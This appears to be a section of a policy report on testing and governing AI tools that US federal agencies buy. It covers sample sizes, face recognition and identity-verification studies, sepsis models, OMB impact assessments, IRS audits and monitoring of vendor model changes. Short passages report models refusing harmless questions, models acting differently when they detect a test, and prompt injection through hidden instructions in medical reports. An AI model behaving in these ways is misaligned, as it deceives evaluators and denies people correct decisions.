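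Because the tool and the examiners worked on the same files, the agency can compare them more precisely by looking only at the files where one was right and the other wrong. If both wrongly denied the same 12 valid claims, the examiners made 24 wrong denials that the tool did not, and the tool made 16 that the examiners did not. The test statistic is the difference divided by the square root of the sum: (24 − 16) / √(24 + 16) ≈ 1.26. This is below the 1.96 threshold for significance at the usual 5% level, so the tool's apparent advantage could be luck. If the proportions stayed the same, the agency would need about 2.4 times as many files for the difference to be significant.

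### How many files are enough

The vendor also said that the tool never invents a diagnosis. If examiners check 300 files and find no invented diagnosis, how strong is the evidence? If the true rate of failure is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent files is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.0099.

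If an agency tests a model on 300 files and finds no invented diagnoses, it can be 95% confident only that the rate of invented diagnoses is below about 1% (roughly 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of files tested). At an agency that decides a million claims a year, a rate just under 1% would still mean almost 10,000 files with an invented diagnosis. The calculation also assumes that the files are independent, so the evidence is weaker if all 300 came from two clinics that use the same forms.

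It takes far more files to check the claim that the tool treats groups alike. Suppose it wrongly denies 5% of valid claims from one group and 7% from another. The number of cases needed in each group is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level. The 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists, which is called its power. *n* is about 2,200 per group for error rates of 0.05 and 0.07, but only about 430 for rates of 0.05 and 0.10.

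Those 2,200 claims must all be valid, because only a valid claim can be wrongly denied. If 40% of claims are valid, the agency needs about 5,500 files from each group, or 11,000 for two groups, and at least two examiners must decide each one again. If each examiner spends an hour per file, that comes to more than ten years of full-time work for one person. A simple random sample would also contain too few people from small groups, so the agency would have to draw extra files from those groups and adjust for this when it calculates overall accuracy.

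Few agencies will want to do this for every tool. But an agency that tests 200 files from each group and finds "no significant difference" still has almost no evidence about whether a two-point gap exists.

### Repeated runs and changed wording

A language model can answer the same question differently on different tries. If each try is independently right with probability *p*, the chance of being right *k* times in a row is *p*ᵏ. For a tool that is right 97% of the time, the chance of ten correct runs is 0.97¹⁰, or about 74%. Similarly, if a summary lists ten medical facts, each with an independent 97% chance of being right, about one summary in four would contain a mistake.

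The pessimistic case is that each run fails independently of the others. At the other extreme, the tool might always succeed on 97% of files and always fail on the remaining 3%, so repeating the runs would make no difference. An agency can find out where its tool falls between these extremes by running each file several times. Kelly and colleagues use a standard formula to estimate the chance that *k* runs would all be right. If *c* out of *n* runs were right, the estimate is C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*), where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*. For example, a model that gets a question right in five runs out of six scores 83% on single tries, but 5/15, or 33%, on four tries in a row.

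Researchers ran 18 models six times on each of 544 questions. Each group of four questions had an original and three close variants that changed names, word order or the layout of a picture. The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries, but their average fell to 85.8% when a model had to answer all four versions correctly four times each. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best on this stricter measure, at 92.4%. Small differences between models also grew. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on the stricter measure.

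Part of that fall occurs simply because a model has 16 chances to fail instead of one. On average, about half the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and half from questions it got right only some of the time. Failing one version of a question only weakly predicted that a model would fail the others. Among the 12 best models, most groups with any failure had just one failed version. An agency that tests a single wording or layout therefore learns less about the others than it might expect.

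The percentages don't carry over to disability claims, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already failed, and they gave the models no tools. But 73% of the wrong answers were errors in reading images, and extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text. Disability files are full of scans, charts and handwriting, so the agency should check those most closely.

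For the disability tool, staff could take a few hundred files, put the documents in a different order, rephrase a doctor's note without changing its meaning, and run each version five times. They could also change only the claimant's name or stated sex. If the recommendation changes in 2% of files when staff rerun them unchanged, but in 5% when the name is different, the name is probably affecting the result. Staff don't need to know the correct decisions to run this check, and it takes far fewer files than comparing error rates. However, it only finds bias that comes from the details staff changed, and would miss bias that works through a home address or a type of disease.

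### Testing the examiners and the tool together

A human examiner signs each decision, so the agency also needs to know how often the tool and the examiner go wrong together. Let *e* be the tool's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that examiners catch, and *w* the share of its correct recommendations that they wrongly overrule. The final error rate is

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*.

Suppose examiners review the recommendations of the tool with the 7% rate of wrong denials, and wrongly overrule 2% of its correct recommendations to approve. If they catch half of its wrong denials, the final rate is about 5.4%. If they are rushed and catch only one in ten, the final rate is about 8.2%, which is higher than the tool's 7% without review.

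To measure this, the agency can have examiners decide a randomly chosen set of files with the tool and the rest without it. It can also plant wrong recommendations among the right ones and count how many the examiners catch. Examiners who know about the test will probably check more carefully than usual, so the result is likely to overstate how well the process works.

In 2024, OMB told agencies to test both the AI and the components that relied on it, and to consider feedback from operators and the people affected. M-25-21's testing rule has no such instruction. Face recognition shows why the instruction was sensible. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the US tied to misidentification, as of March 2026. Police held Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant,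 for 11 hours over a carjacking, although surveillance footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant. The software produced a bad match, and the people using it missed evidence that should have ruled her out.

### Testing an algorithm and testing a product

Federal bodies have tested vendors' face recognition on a scale few agencies could match. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019, *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*). The photographs came from police bookings, visa and immigration applications, and border crossings.

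For each demographic group, NIST measured false positives, in which the algorithm matches photographs of two different people, and false negatives, in which it fails to match two photographs of the same person. False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3. A test that measured only false negatives would have missed the larger differences between groups.

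Which groups had the highest error rates also depended on the photographs. With police photographs, which have standardized lighting, false negatives were most common among Asian people and American Indians. With the poorer border photographs, they were generally more common among people born in Africa and the Caribbean. An agency that read only the police-photograph results could have misjudged its own border checks. Grother and colleagues advise owners to test their algorithm on their own images, even when NIST has published results for it.

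Developers can still submit new algorithms to NIST's program when they are ready. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* lists each algorithm's error rates by group, and the trade publication Biometric Update counts more than 350 algorithms in the test that compares one face with another. These results help buyers, but NIST tests the matching algorithm, not the product built around it.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for other agencies, tested five whole products that check people's identity online. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. Between August 2023 and April 2024, 3,991 volunteers used their own phones to photograph their identity cards and faces, once for each product, in random order. GSA aimed for about 4,000 people so that it could tell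 random errors from real differences between racial and ethnic groups, according to its *Equity Study reaches 4000 participants*. The study used animal names as pseudonyms for the vendors.

| Product | Genuine users rejected | Margin, in percentage points | Groups outside the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marmot | 10.5% | ±4.5 | None |
| Badger | 14.3% | ±7.9 | None |
| Wombat | 14.6% | ±4.9 | Asian American and Pacific Islander users, rejected less often |
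| Dingo | 15.8% | ±5.5 | Black users and those with the darkest skin, rejected more often |
| Hedgehog | 53.1% | ±8.2 | None reported |

The margins account for false alarms, which become more likely as an agency compares more groups. In ten independent comparisons at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Fatima and colleagues therefore drew 1,000 new samples at random from their participants and recorded the largest deviation for any group in each sample. They set a single margin wide enough to cover nearly all of these deviations, and called a product inequitable if any group fell outside it.

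"Equitable" therefore means less than it sounds. Badger could have rejected 22% of one group, against 14.3% overall, and still passed. The group with the darkest skin had only 576 people, and three more products came close to the upper limit for that group. With a smaller sample and wider margins, Dingo might have passed as well.

Even the best of the five products rejected about one genuine person in ten. Biometric Update reports that an algorithm ranked 112th in one of NIST's categories failed to match about 1% of genuine pairs. The two figures measure different things, on different people and at different settings. GSA's volunteers took photographs in their own homes, and a product could reject them because it misread a card or could not confirm that the face was live. But people who apply for benefits online will face the same obstacles. Three of the products used matching algorithms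 that NIST had tested, yet an agency that relied on NIST's scores alone would not have known how often the whole product rejected genuine people.

The study probably understates the problem, because it left out people who gave up partway. It also doesn't report how often the products accepted frauds, so a low rejection rate could come from lax checks. Because the vendors are anonymous, another agency can't tell which product rejected more than half of its genuine users. Nextgov/FCW's *GSA testing finds variations in the accuracy of digital ID verification tech* (2024) reports that GSA called the results preliminary and expected to publish a final version in 2025.

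### When the vendor and the buyer measure different things

Hospitals learned a similar lesson from software that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, which sells medical record software, released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Researchers usually score such models by the chance that the model ranks a random patient who develops sepsis above one who does not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports scores from 0.47 to 0.83 for Epic's first model in outside tests, and the lowest is worse than guessing.

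Some of the disagreement with Epic was about what counts as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis was not wrong but identified sepsis from billing codes, which the researchers considered imprecise. A vendor of the disability tool could similarly count the original decision as correct, but it would then be reporting how well the tool imitates past examiners, including their mistakes.

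The first model was also weak because it used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so the model's predictions partly reflected the doctor's judgment. Old claim files carry the same risk if they contain an examiner's notes.

Epic released a second version in 2022 and reported scores of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. This time the scores, 0.82 to 0.92, were close to or higher than Epic's. The new version also outperformed the old one at every site.

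Yet the local tests showed, as Epic's headline figures did not, that to catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system would have to set the alarm at a score of 14 out of 100, and another at 37. They also showed that only 13% to 26% of the patients who set off an alarm at those settings had sepsis. A hospital that copied another's setting could miss many cases or overwhelm its nurses with false alarms. An agency that copied another agency's cutoff for flagging doubtful claims could have the same problem.

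The test also left out some difficult patients. On Epic's advice, Wong and colleagues excluded people who developed sepsis within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet, because early scores were unstable. These patients made up between 10% and 30% of all sepsis cases, depending on the site, and the published accuracy doesn't cover them. If a vendor suggests leaving incomplete files out of a test, the agency should ask whether the tool will also leave them out in use.

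### Why a good score can mislead

Kelly and colleagues keep 432 of their 544 questions private so that developers can't train on them. Most of an agency's closed files are already confidential, but some claimants sue after losing their appeals, and courts then publish opinions that describe the medical evidence and the outcome. A language model's training data may well include these opinions. To avoid this, the agency can leave out claims that went to court or use claims it closed after the model's training ended. It should also hold back some files for testing the tool again after an update.

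Another weakness of public benchmarks is that they measure tasks other than the agency's own. A model that solves hard logical problems may still misread a form. Kelly and colleagues found that people did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. The models' accuracy was among its lowest on counting objects and reading text in images, which people found easy. A manager's sense of which tasks are hard is therefore a poor guide to where a model will fail.

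The agency also has to test the same configuration that its examiners will use, because the model's name alone doesn't identify it. Many models have a setting for how much reasoning they do before answering, and more reasoning usually costs more. On the strict test of consistency, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 67.6% at its highest setting and 35.3% at a low one. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and rule-following tasks when the researchers turned its reasoning down from high to low. If a vendor demonstrates the tool at the highest setting and then delivers it at a cheaper one, the test results no longer apply. The agency should record the model version, the reasoning setting, the vendor's instructions, the search function and any filters, and check that the delivered product matches.

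Refusals can also distort a score. Claude Opus 5.5 declined to answer in 1.6% of runs on these harmless questions. A medical file that mentions an overdose or a suicide attempt might also trigger a safety filter. The agency should count refusals as failures, because leaving them out will overstate accuracy for claimants with such files.

Finally, a model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently than it would in ordinary use. Language models sometimes state in their written reasoning that a task looks artificial, and a model could also detect a test without writing that down. This is probably a small risk when testing accuracy on real claim files, which look the same in a test as in daily work. It matters more for invented scenarios that check whether the tool will open files it shouldn't. Testers can reduce the risk by building these scenarios from genuine files and running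 them through the ordinary service, but they can't be sure they have removed it.

### Rare failures and deliberate attacks

With 1,000 well-chosen files, an agency can check a claim of 95% accuracy to within about 1.4 percentage points. With several thousand more, it can detect a modest difference between groups. It can also measure how consistent the tool is and test whether examiners do better with it. These results describe average performance on files like those in the sample.

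The same test can't rule out rare failures. If the tool fails on one file in 50,000, a sample of 1,000 has a 2% chance of including such a failure. The agency would need to test about 150,000 files without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate was below one in 50,000. It can also target cases where it expects failures, for example by collecting 300 files on a single uncommon disease, but this works only for the diseases someone thinks to check.

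Deliberate attacks, such as instructions hidden in a medical report, are even harder to test for because they don't occur at a fixed rate. A representative who finds one that works can use it in every claim. If testers try 300 attacks and all fail, the agency can't conclude that fewer than 1% would succeed, because those 300 are not a random sample of what attackers will try. The agency would gain more by removing hidden text before the model reads a file and having examiners check the original records behind any recommendation that seems inconsistent with the rest of the evidence.

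## Impact assessments and the information they depend on

After an agency tests the disability tool, someone has to decide whether the results are good enough and whether the agency can accept the failures that testing could not rule out. OMB requires the agency to explain its reasoning in an AI impact assessment before it deploys the tool. The assessment covers one use of AI. In it, the agency explains what it wants from the AI, what evidence supports the choice, whom the AI could harm, and which official accepts the remaining risk.

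### How an impact assessment differs from other federal reviews

An agency uses the impact assessment to interpret test results on how the tool performs. If the tool denies 7% of valid claims, the agency should explain in the assessment what happens to those claimants, how long an appeal takes, and why it considers the rate acceptable.

Agencies also write privacy impact assessments, which the E-Government Act of 2002 requires for many systems that handle information about identifiable people. These cover what personal information a system collects, why the agency needs it and who can see it. A security authorization, usually called an authorization to operate, is an official's decision to let an information system run despite its remaining security risks. In M-25-21, OMB separates this decision from accepting the risk of an AI use, and neither replaces the other. The Internal Revenue Service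 (IRS, 2026) makes the same distinction in its internal AI policy and also requires its own privacy assessment.

The separation makes sense, because a tool can store medical records securely, show them only to authorized examiners, and still recommend denying one valid claim in ten. But it also removes a convenient checkpoint. In 2024, OMB told agencies to enforce the minimum practices through existing processes wherever possible, such as the authorization to operate. Staff who grant authorizations can still hold back a tool that has no impact assessment, but M-25-21 doesn't direct them to.

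Even that checkpoint would not have been completely reliable. The Department of Agriculture requires an authorization for every IT system. But its inspector general found that the department did not fully meet the security and governance requirements for its critical AI systems, according to the trade publication MeriTalk.

### The seven elements

OMB lists seven things that every assessment must cover. For the disability tool, the information would come from these places:

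| Element | What the agency can supply | What it needs from the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and expected benefit | The purpose, and how well the present process works | Little, apart from claims to test |
| Data and model capability | Its test results and a description of its claim files | An account of how the developer and vendor trained the model |
| Potential impacts | What a wrong decision does to a claimant, and the planned safeguards | Known failures, including those at other customers |
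| Reassessment | Dates and test procedures | Notice of changes to the model |
| Costs | Staff time and expected savings | The price |
| Independent review | A reviewer and their comments | Answers to the reviewer's questions |
| Acceptance of risk | A signature | Nothing |

The agency can write most of this without the vendor's help. Only the second element depends heavily on information that the developer may refuse to give.

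Agencies may not have the rest of the information at hand. For the first element, OMB wants agencies to compare the expected benefit with the existing process, using specific metrics or qualitative analysis, and suggests measuring costs and customer experience. An agency can only make this comparison if it has already been measuring them. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the IRS, found that the IRS had not surveyed taxpayers after live chat sessions since September 2022. MeriTalk reports that the IRS did ask two questions after automated chatbot sessions and told taxpayers it was collecting the answers to improve the service. IRS officials told the auditors that they neither collected nor reviewed the answers. The chat services may not be high-impact AI, but an agency that worked this way could not show that an AI tool had improved anyone's experience.

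Agencies also underuse the results of their own decisions. The IRS uses AI models to help choose which tax returns to audit, and the audit results show whether the selections were good. TIGTA's *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results* (2025) concluded that the IRS could use those results in the models and better evaluate their performance. A benefits agency has similar evidence in its appeals and reopened claims, though these are not typical of all claims.

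The third element covers the effects on people's privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, along with the effects of not using the AI. The agency can therefore count the harm its present process does, such as the months a disabled claimant goes without income while waiting for a correct decision. In 2024, OMB also required agencies to assess how the AI might fail, both by itself and when staff used it, and barred them from using it if the benefits did not "meaningfully outweigh" the risks. M-25-21 doesn't include that weighing, although an agency must still stop using AI whose risks it can't properly reduce.

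OMB asks only for a summary of direct costs and any expected savings, but the savings an agency claims can conflict with the safeguards it promises elsewhere in the assessment. Suppose the vendor says the tool cuts an examiner's time on each file from 60 minutes to 20. Over a million claims a year, that saves about 667,000 hours. In the section on impacts, the agency may promise that examiners will prevent wrong denials by checking every cited page against the file. If the checking takes 15 minutes per file, the saving falls to about 417,000 hours. An assessment that includes both the full saving and careful checking is inconsistent, and a reviewer can see this without knowing anything about the model.

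The agency chooses its own schedule for reassessment, since OMB sets no minimum interval. It must also plan to reassess the tool after a significant modification, which OMB defines as an update that alters the AI's impact enough to make earlier evaluations, training or documentation misleading. The agency can write this plan by itself but can't carry it out unless someone tells it about the update.

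### Summarizing training data that the agency has never seen

The second element, a summary of the data used in the AI's "design, development, training, testing, and operation", is the hardest for an agency that buys a frontier model. OMB requires the agency to describe how the data was collected and prepared, and to state whether it suits the purpose. When applicable, the agency must also describe information in the data about classes that federal law protects from discrimination, such as race, sex, age and disability.

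These instructions work well for a small model that predicts fraud from a table of past payments. Staff can list the columns, check whether any of them records race, and consider whether another, such as ZIP code, could stand in for it. The instructions work much less well for a language model, because its training text mentions every protected class countless times. A truthful summary could list every class without helping the official who reads it. The agency's own files raise a similar difficulty. Every claim file describes someone's disability, and the legal standard for Social Security disability benefits takes age into account for many claimants. The presence of this information therefore does not indicate discrimination, and the agency has to test how the tool uses it.

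Frontier developers rarely describe their training data in detail, and training data was among the subjects on which companies scored worst in the 2025 transparency index. In 2024, OMB required an agency that couldn't get the data after a reasonable effort to obtain enough descriptive information from the vendor to complete the assessment. At a minimum, the agency had to document where the data came from, how well it represented the people or cases in question, and how the agency or vendor had dealt with any gaps.

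M-25-21 omits both the rule and most of the list. OMB now mentions the origin of training data only in its procurement advice, which encourages agencies to document it if practicable. OMB also does not say what an agency should do if the developer discloses almost nothing. Under a strict reading, the assessment would be incomplete and the agency could not use the model. That would exclude many of the strongest models, which OMB is unlikely to have intended, since the memorandum urges agencies to adopt AI faster. The agency could instead read the text loosely and count one sentence, such as "the developer used public and licensed text", as a summary. OMB sets no minimum level of detail, so an agency in a hurry will probably choose the loose reading.

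An agency can set a higher standard. The IRS tells project teams to require "sufficient descriptive information" from vendors to complete the impact assessment, which restores much of the 2024 rule. But under the policy, the IRS judges what is sufficient.

For the disability tool, asking each company about the data it handled itself would help. An integrator knows whether it trained the model further and on what data. If it used a private insurer's past decisions, the tool may have learned to apply that insurer's standards and repeat its mistakes. Information about this training is more relevant to claimants than a list of websites, and the integrator has less excuse for withholding it. The agency can describe the test files and the claim files itself.

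The agency may have to write "unknown" for the developer's original data, followed by the test results that partly make up for the missing information. Error rates for different groups on the agency's own claims are better evidence of discrimination than any description of the training text. This evidence is weakest for small groups and uncommon diseases, because the agency has few files to test. The missing information matters most in these cases, because the agency could have used known gaps in the training data to decide where to look.

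The agency should also keep the vendor's statements distinct from its own findings. Suppose a system card says that the developer "evaluated the model for bias across demographic groups", and staff copy the sentence into the assessment's civil rights section. Later readers may think the agency did the evaluation, or at least checked it. Adding "according to the developer, which has not shared the results" would prevent this.

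### The reviewer and the official who signs

OMB requires a review by someone "within the agency who has not been involved in the development". For a purchased tool, this excludes almost nobody at the agency, because the vendor and the developer built it. Even the manager who chose the tool and pressed for the contract could arguably do the review. A sensible agency would also exclude anyone who selected the tool, will run it, or has promised savings from it.

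The 2024 rule had the same loophole, but two other requirements narrowed it. OMB assigned the first evaluation to the Chief AI Officer, an AI oversight board or another suitable office that already had testing duties. Later reviews, required at least once a year, had to involve an internal authority with no direct part in developing or operating the system, so a manager who ran the claims program could not have filled that role.

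At the IRS, a standing AI Assurance Team of experts from several business units reviews how each high-impact use meets the minimum practices. The team must record the outcome in the IRS's inventory of AI uses before anyone accepts the risk. A standing team is probably better than a new reviewer for each tool, because it sees many assessments and can notice when two projects make the same mistake or get different answers from the same vendor.

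Internal reviewers have the advantage that they can read confidential files without a new legal agreement, know the rules of the program, and can ask examiners how they would use the tool. Reviewers need more knowledge of the agency than of neural networks to find many of the likely faults in an assessment, such as an inflated saving or a test that left out handwritten files.

The reviewer of an impact assessment usually works for the same leaders who want the tool. M-25-21 doesn't give the reviewer the power to stop the tool, or require the official who accepts the risk to answer the reviewer's comments. A reviewer who expects to be ignored has little reason to look hard for problems. An outside reviewer would have fewer conflicts of interest, but wouldn't necessarily learn more about the model, because if the developer has told the agency nothing about the training data, both reviewers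 would be relying on the same system card.

The last element is the signature of the person who accepts the risk. OMB wants agencies to give this responsibility to trained officials at the "lowest appropriate level" and encourages them to pick people accountable for the program's results. For the disability tool, that might be the head of the claims division, who knows what a wrong denial does to a claimant and will have to deal with the appeals. But this official may also be under pressure to clear a backlog, which makes a fast tool attractive.

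At the IRS, the leaders of each business unit may choose the official accountable for an AI use. That official decides whether the use is high-impact, and the decision is subject to review. The same official later accepts the risks, and operational use can begin once they approve it. The inventory must record their name and the date, so the IRS should at least be able to find out who approved the tool if something goes wrong.

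### What auditors found

OMB does not require agencies to publish their impact assessments. Agencies do publish inventories of AI uses, plans for complying with M-25-21, and summaries of waivers and of decisions that a presumed high-impact use is not high-impact. People outside government therefore learn about the quality of the assessments mostly from auditors.

The IRS is the best-documented case. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, counted 126 active AI uses in the IRS's inventory as of June 2025. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 65 were either too sensitive to report publicly or exempt as research projects. The other 61 match the number FedScoop found for the IRS in the Treasury Department's public inventory. Bracken (2026) reports in *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* that agencies' inventories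 have had missing information, inaccuracies and inconsistencies for years. If an inventory leaves out a tool, an auditor who works from that inventory won't know to ask for the tool's assessment.

TIGTA then audited how the IRS manages the risks of AI. It issued its report, *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Practices*, on 24 September 2026, according to Targeted News Service. Cohn (2026) reports in *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* that the IRS was using AI for hundreds of purposes and in some cases had not yet assessed the risks.

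Bracken reports that IRS staff told the auditors they had been checking the quality of the data for their AI uses. Of five cases, one had documents describing how staff did the testing, and the other four had no testing documentation. IRS managers acknowledged that better records would probably improve decisions about risk, but TIGTA found that they "did not prioritize" documenting or standardizing the checks for high-impact models. TIGTA warned that without written procedures, the AI could produce inaccurate or biased results and cause significant financial losses.

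Five cases are too few to estimate how often the IRS lacks such records. The finding still matters because, without records, nobody else can confirm that staff did the checks, though they may well have. TIGTA recommended that the IRS adopt standard procedures for assessing data and document whether the data suits each use. The IRS agreed and said it had already made these changes.

The IRS also agreed to follow OMB's minimum practices, and said it would complete impact assessments "as of November 2026" for high-impact uses already in operation. That was about seven months after OMB's deadline of 3 April 2026.

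In November 2024, TIGTA's *Governance Efforts Should Be Accelerated* (2024) recommended that the IRS speed up work on its new AI governance structure, and the IRS agreed. It issued an interim policy in March 2025 and a permanent one in February 2026. The permanent policy lists all seven elements of the assessment. So by the time of the audit, the IRS had suitable written rules but had not applied them to every tool. Vendor secrecy doesn't explain the missing records either, because the IRS could have documented its own checks regardless of what vendors disclosed.

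Auditors have found earlier steps missing at other agencies. Bracken's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that the inspector general of the Small Business Administration, which backs loans to small firms, said in September 2026 that the agency needed an AI governance board and better classification of high-impact uses. If an agency wrongly classifies a tool as ordinary, M-25-21 does not require an impact assessment for it. Nextgov's *DHS must do more to appropriately govern AI, watchdog finds* (2025) describes a report in which the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general praised several steps, including the appointment of a chief AI officer, but identified 20 areas for improvement. The inspector general judged the department against older rules because the report came out before M-25-21.

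### Are the assessments just paperwork?

These documents may change very little. The people who want the tool write the assessment, a colleague comments on it, and their manager signs it. OMB sets no error rate above which an agency must reject a tool, and the public usually can't read the assessment. An agency could fill in all seven elements with the vendor's sales material and deploy the tool it had already chosen. The IRS's catch-up effort adds to this suspicion, because officials will find it hard to reject a tool that staff already depend on.

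The main reply is that the requirement gives auditors something to check. TIGTA could report that the IRS had fallen short because OMB had specified what a high-impact use requires. Without that standard, the auditors would have had to make their own case for how carefully a tax agency should examine its models. A signature also makes it harder for an agency to blame the vendor or "the system" for a bad decision, because a named official had the reviewer's comments and decided to proceed.

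This reply is right about auditors but overstates the value of the signature. M-25-21 sets no penalty for signing a poor assessment, and the official may have moved to another job before the errors are found. The record is worth more than the signature if someone outside the project could check it. For the disability tool, the record should identify the version tested, the files used and the errors found, and attribute every other statement to whoever made it. If the tool is later found to reject people with one uncommon disease, an auditor could then tell whether the agency had tested for this or had taken the vendor's word.

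## Model changes after purchase

A record of which version the agency tested is important because the vendor can change the tool even the day after an official signs the assessment. An agency that uses a commercial model as an online service doesn't hold a copy of it, so the vendor or the developer can change the model on its servers without changing the name the examiner sees. The test results then describe a version the agency no longer uses.

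### How a passed test expires

Vendors announce some changes. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) reports that Anthropic told developers on 30 September 2026 that it would retire one version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November, and recommended Sonnet 5.5 as a replacement. Other changes are harder to notice. The vendor might edit the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every file. It might tighten a safety filter, so that the tool refuses more files. It might send files that look easy to a cheaper model, and misjudge which ones are easy. It might also quantize the model, which means storing each weight with less precision to save money and sometimes makes the model less accurate.

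Companies don't always disclose such changes. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) examined nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Only two disclosed a technique that could alter the answers. One quantized its models, and the other used semantic caching, which reuses a stored answer when a new question resembles an old one. In the disability tool, semantic caching could give one claimant the answer generated for another claimant's file.

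The agency's cases can also change even if the vendor changes nothing. A court may reinterpret the legal standard, a hospital chain may adopt a new record format, or a new disease may appear in the files. Claimants' representatives may learn what kinds of medical reports get favorable results from the tool and tailor their reports to match.

### The monitoring duty

Under M-25-21's monitoring practice, agencies must test the AI in use and have people review it "where feasible". OMB also tells them to design their monitoring to detect unforeseen circumstances and changes to the AI system, the data, or the context of use. If they find a problem, they must reduce the risk and keep their documentation accurate.

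"Where feasible" qualifies the testing and human review, but not the instruction about what the monitoring should detect. An agency therefore can't excuse missing a new model by saying the vendor never mentioned it. It would also struggle to argue that testing was infeasible for a tool its examiners query all day. But OMB doesn't say how often to test, so an agency that reran its tests every three years could claim to comply.

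### What counts as a significant modification

The agency has to reassess the tool after a significant modification. OMB defines this as an update that makes earlier evaluations, training or documentation misleading to users, overseers or the people affected. The update can be to the AI application or to the conditions or context of its use, including a significant change of scope or purpose. Because the definition depends on the effect of a change, not its size, an agency often has to retest the tool to find out whether a reassessment is required.

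Suppose the vendor installs a new model version under the same product name. Of 400 valid claims, each version wrongly denies 28, but only 10 of those errors are the same. The old version mostly misread handwriting, while the new one underrates mental illness. Examiners whom the agency trained to double-check handwriting are now checking for the wrong problem. Their training is therefore misleading, and the update seems to meet the definition, even though the vendor could call it minor because the error rate is unchanged. If the new version wrongly denied mostly the same claims as the old one, the update probably would not meet the definition, even if the developer had rebuilt the model from scratch.

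In a second case, the model stays the same but the vendor adds a sentence to the system prompt, telling the model to recommend approval only if the records "clearly" support the claim. OMB's definition covers the whole application, so this edit can count as a significant modification even though the developer could truthfully say that the model hasn't changed. The word "clearly" could affect every borderline claim, and if wrong denials rise from 7% to 11%, the edit is a significant modification. An instruction to write dates in the American style almost certainly isn't one. The agency can't tell these edits apart unless it sees the new prompt or reruns its files.

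In the third case, the agency itself makes the change, using the unmodified tool to decide whether people who already receive benefits still qualify. The files look similar, but the earlier tests didn't measure how well the tool judges continued eligibility. OMB's definition includes a change of purpose, although its rule on reassessment refers to modifications "to an underlying AI system", which hasn't changed here. The mismatch probably does no harm, because decisions on continued eligibility are on the list of presumed high-impact purposes and the new use therefore needs its own assessment anyway. But the vendor has nothing to report, so only the agency can catch the change.

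The definition doesn't fit slow changes in the claims well, because nobody has made an "update". If a new disease gradually grows to 5% of files, the agency has to rely on its monitoring to notice.

### Rerunning the same files

The simplest way to detect a change in the tool is to keep a fixed set of files from the pre-deployment test and rerun them on a schedule. Suppose the agency keeps 500 files with settled answers and first runs them several times in the same week. About 2% of recommendations, or 10 files, differ from one run to the next by chance. A month later, 25 differ from the original run. The standard deviation is √(500 × 0.02 × 0.98) ≈ 3.1, so 25 is almost five standard deviations above the expected 10, and something has almost certainly changed.

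It's harder to show that the tool has become worse. If 17 of the 25 changed recommendations went from right to wrong and 8 went from wrong to right, the test for comparing the tool with examiners gives (17 − 8) / √(17 + 8) = 1.8, just short of 1.96. The agency would know that the tool had changed, but would need to run more files to know whether it was less accurate.

Frequent testing also produces false alarms, just as comparing many groups does. If an agency tests an unchanged tool every month for a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 46% at the 5% significance level. At the 1% level the chance falls to 11%, but the agency will miss more small changes. A reasonable compromise is to use the 5% level and treat an alarm as a reason to run more files rather than as grounds for complaining to the vendor.

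Old files can't show whether the claims have changed, so examiners also need to decide a fresh sample without the tool, perhaps 200 files each quarter. If the tool's accuracy falls on both old and new files, the tool has probably changed. If it falls only on new files, the claims may have changed, or the vendor may have trained the model on the old files after seeing them every month. The agency can check for such training by using files it has never sent to the vendor.

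### Comparing answers without an answer key

Gao and colleagues developed a method for detecting model changes that doesn't require correct answers, which examiners take a long time to establish. The tester sends the same prompts to a model many times, repeats this later or with another provider, and checks whether both sets of answers could have come from the same model. For an open model, the tester can generate the first set from the developer's published weights. For a closed model, the first set can come from the same service at an earlier date, so an agency should save the tool's full answers from its first test.

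The method compares pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which both have the same character or word fragment. It then calculates

*D* = average match between two old answers + average match between two new answers − 2 × average match between an old and a new answer.

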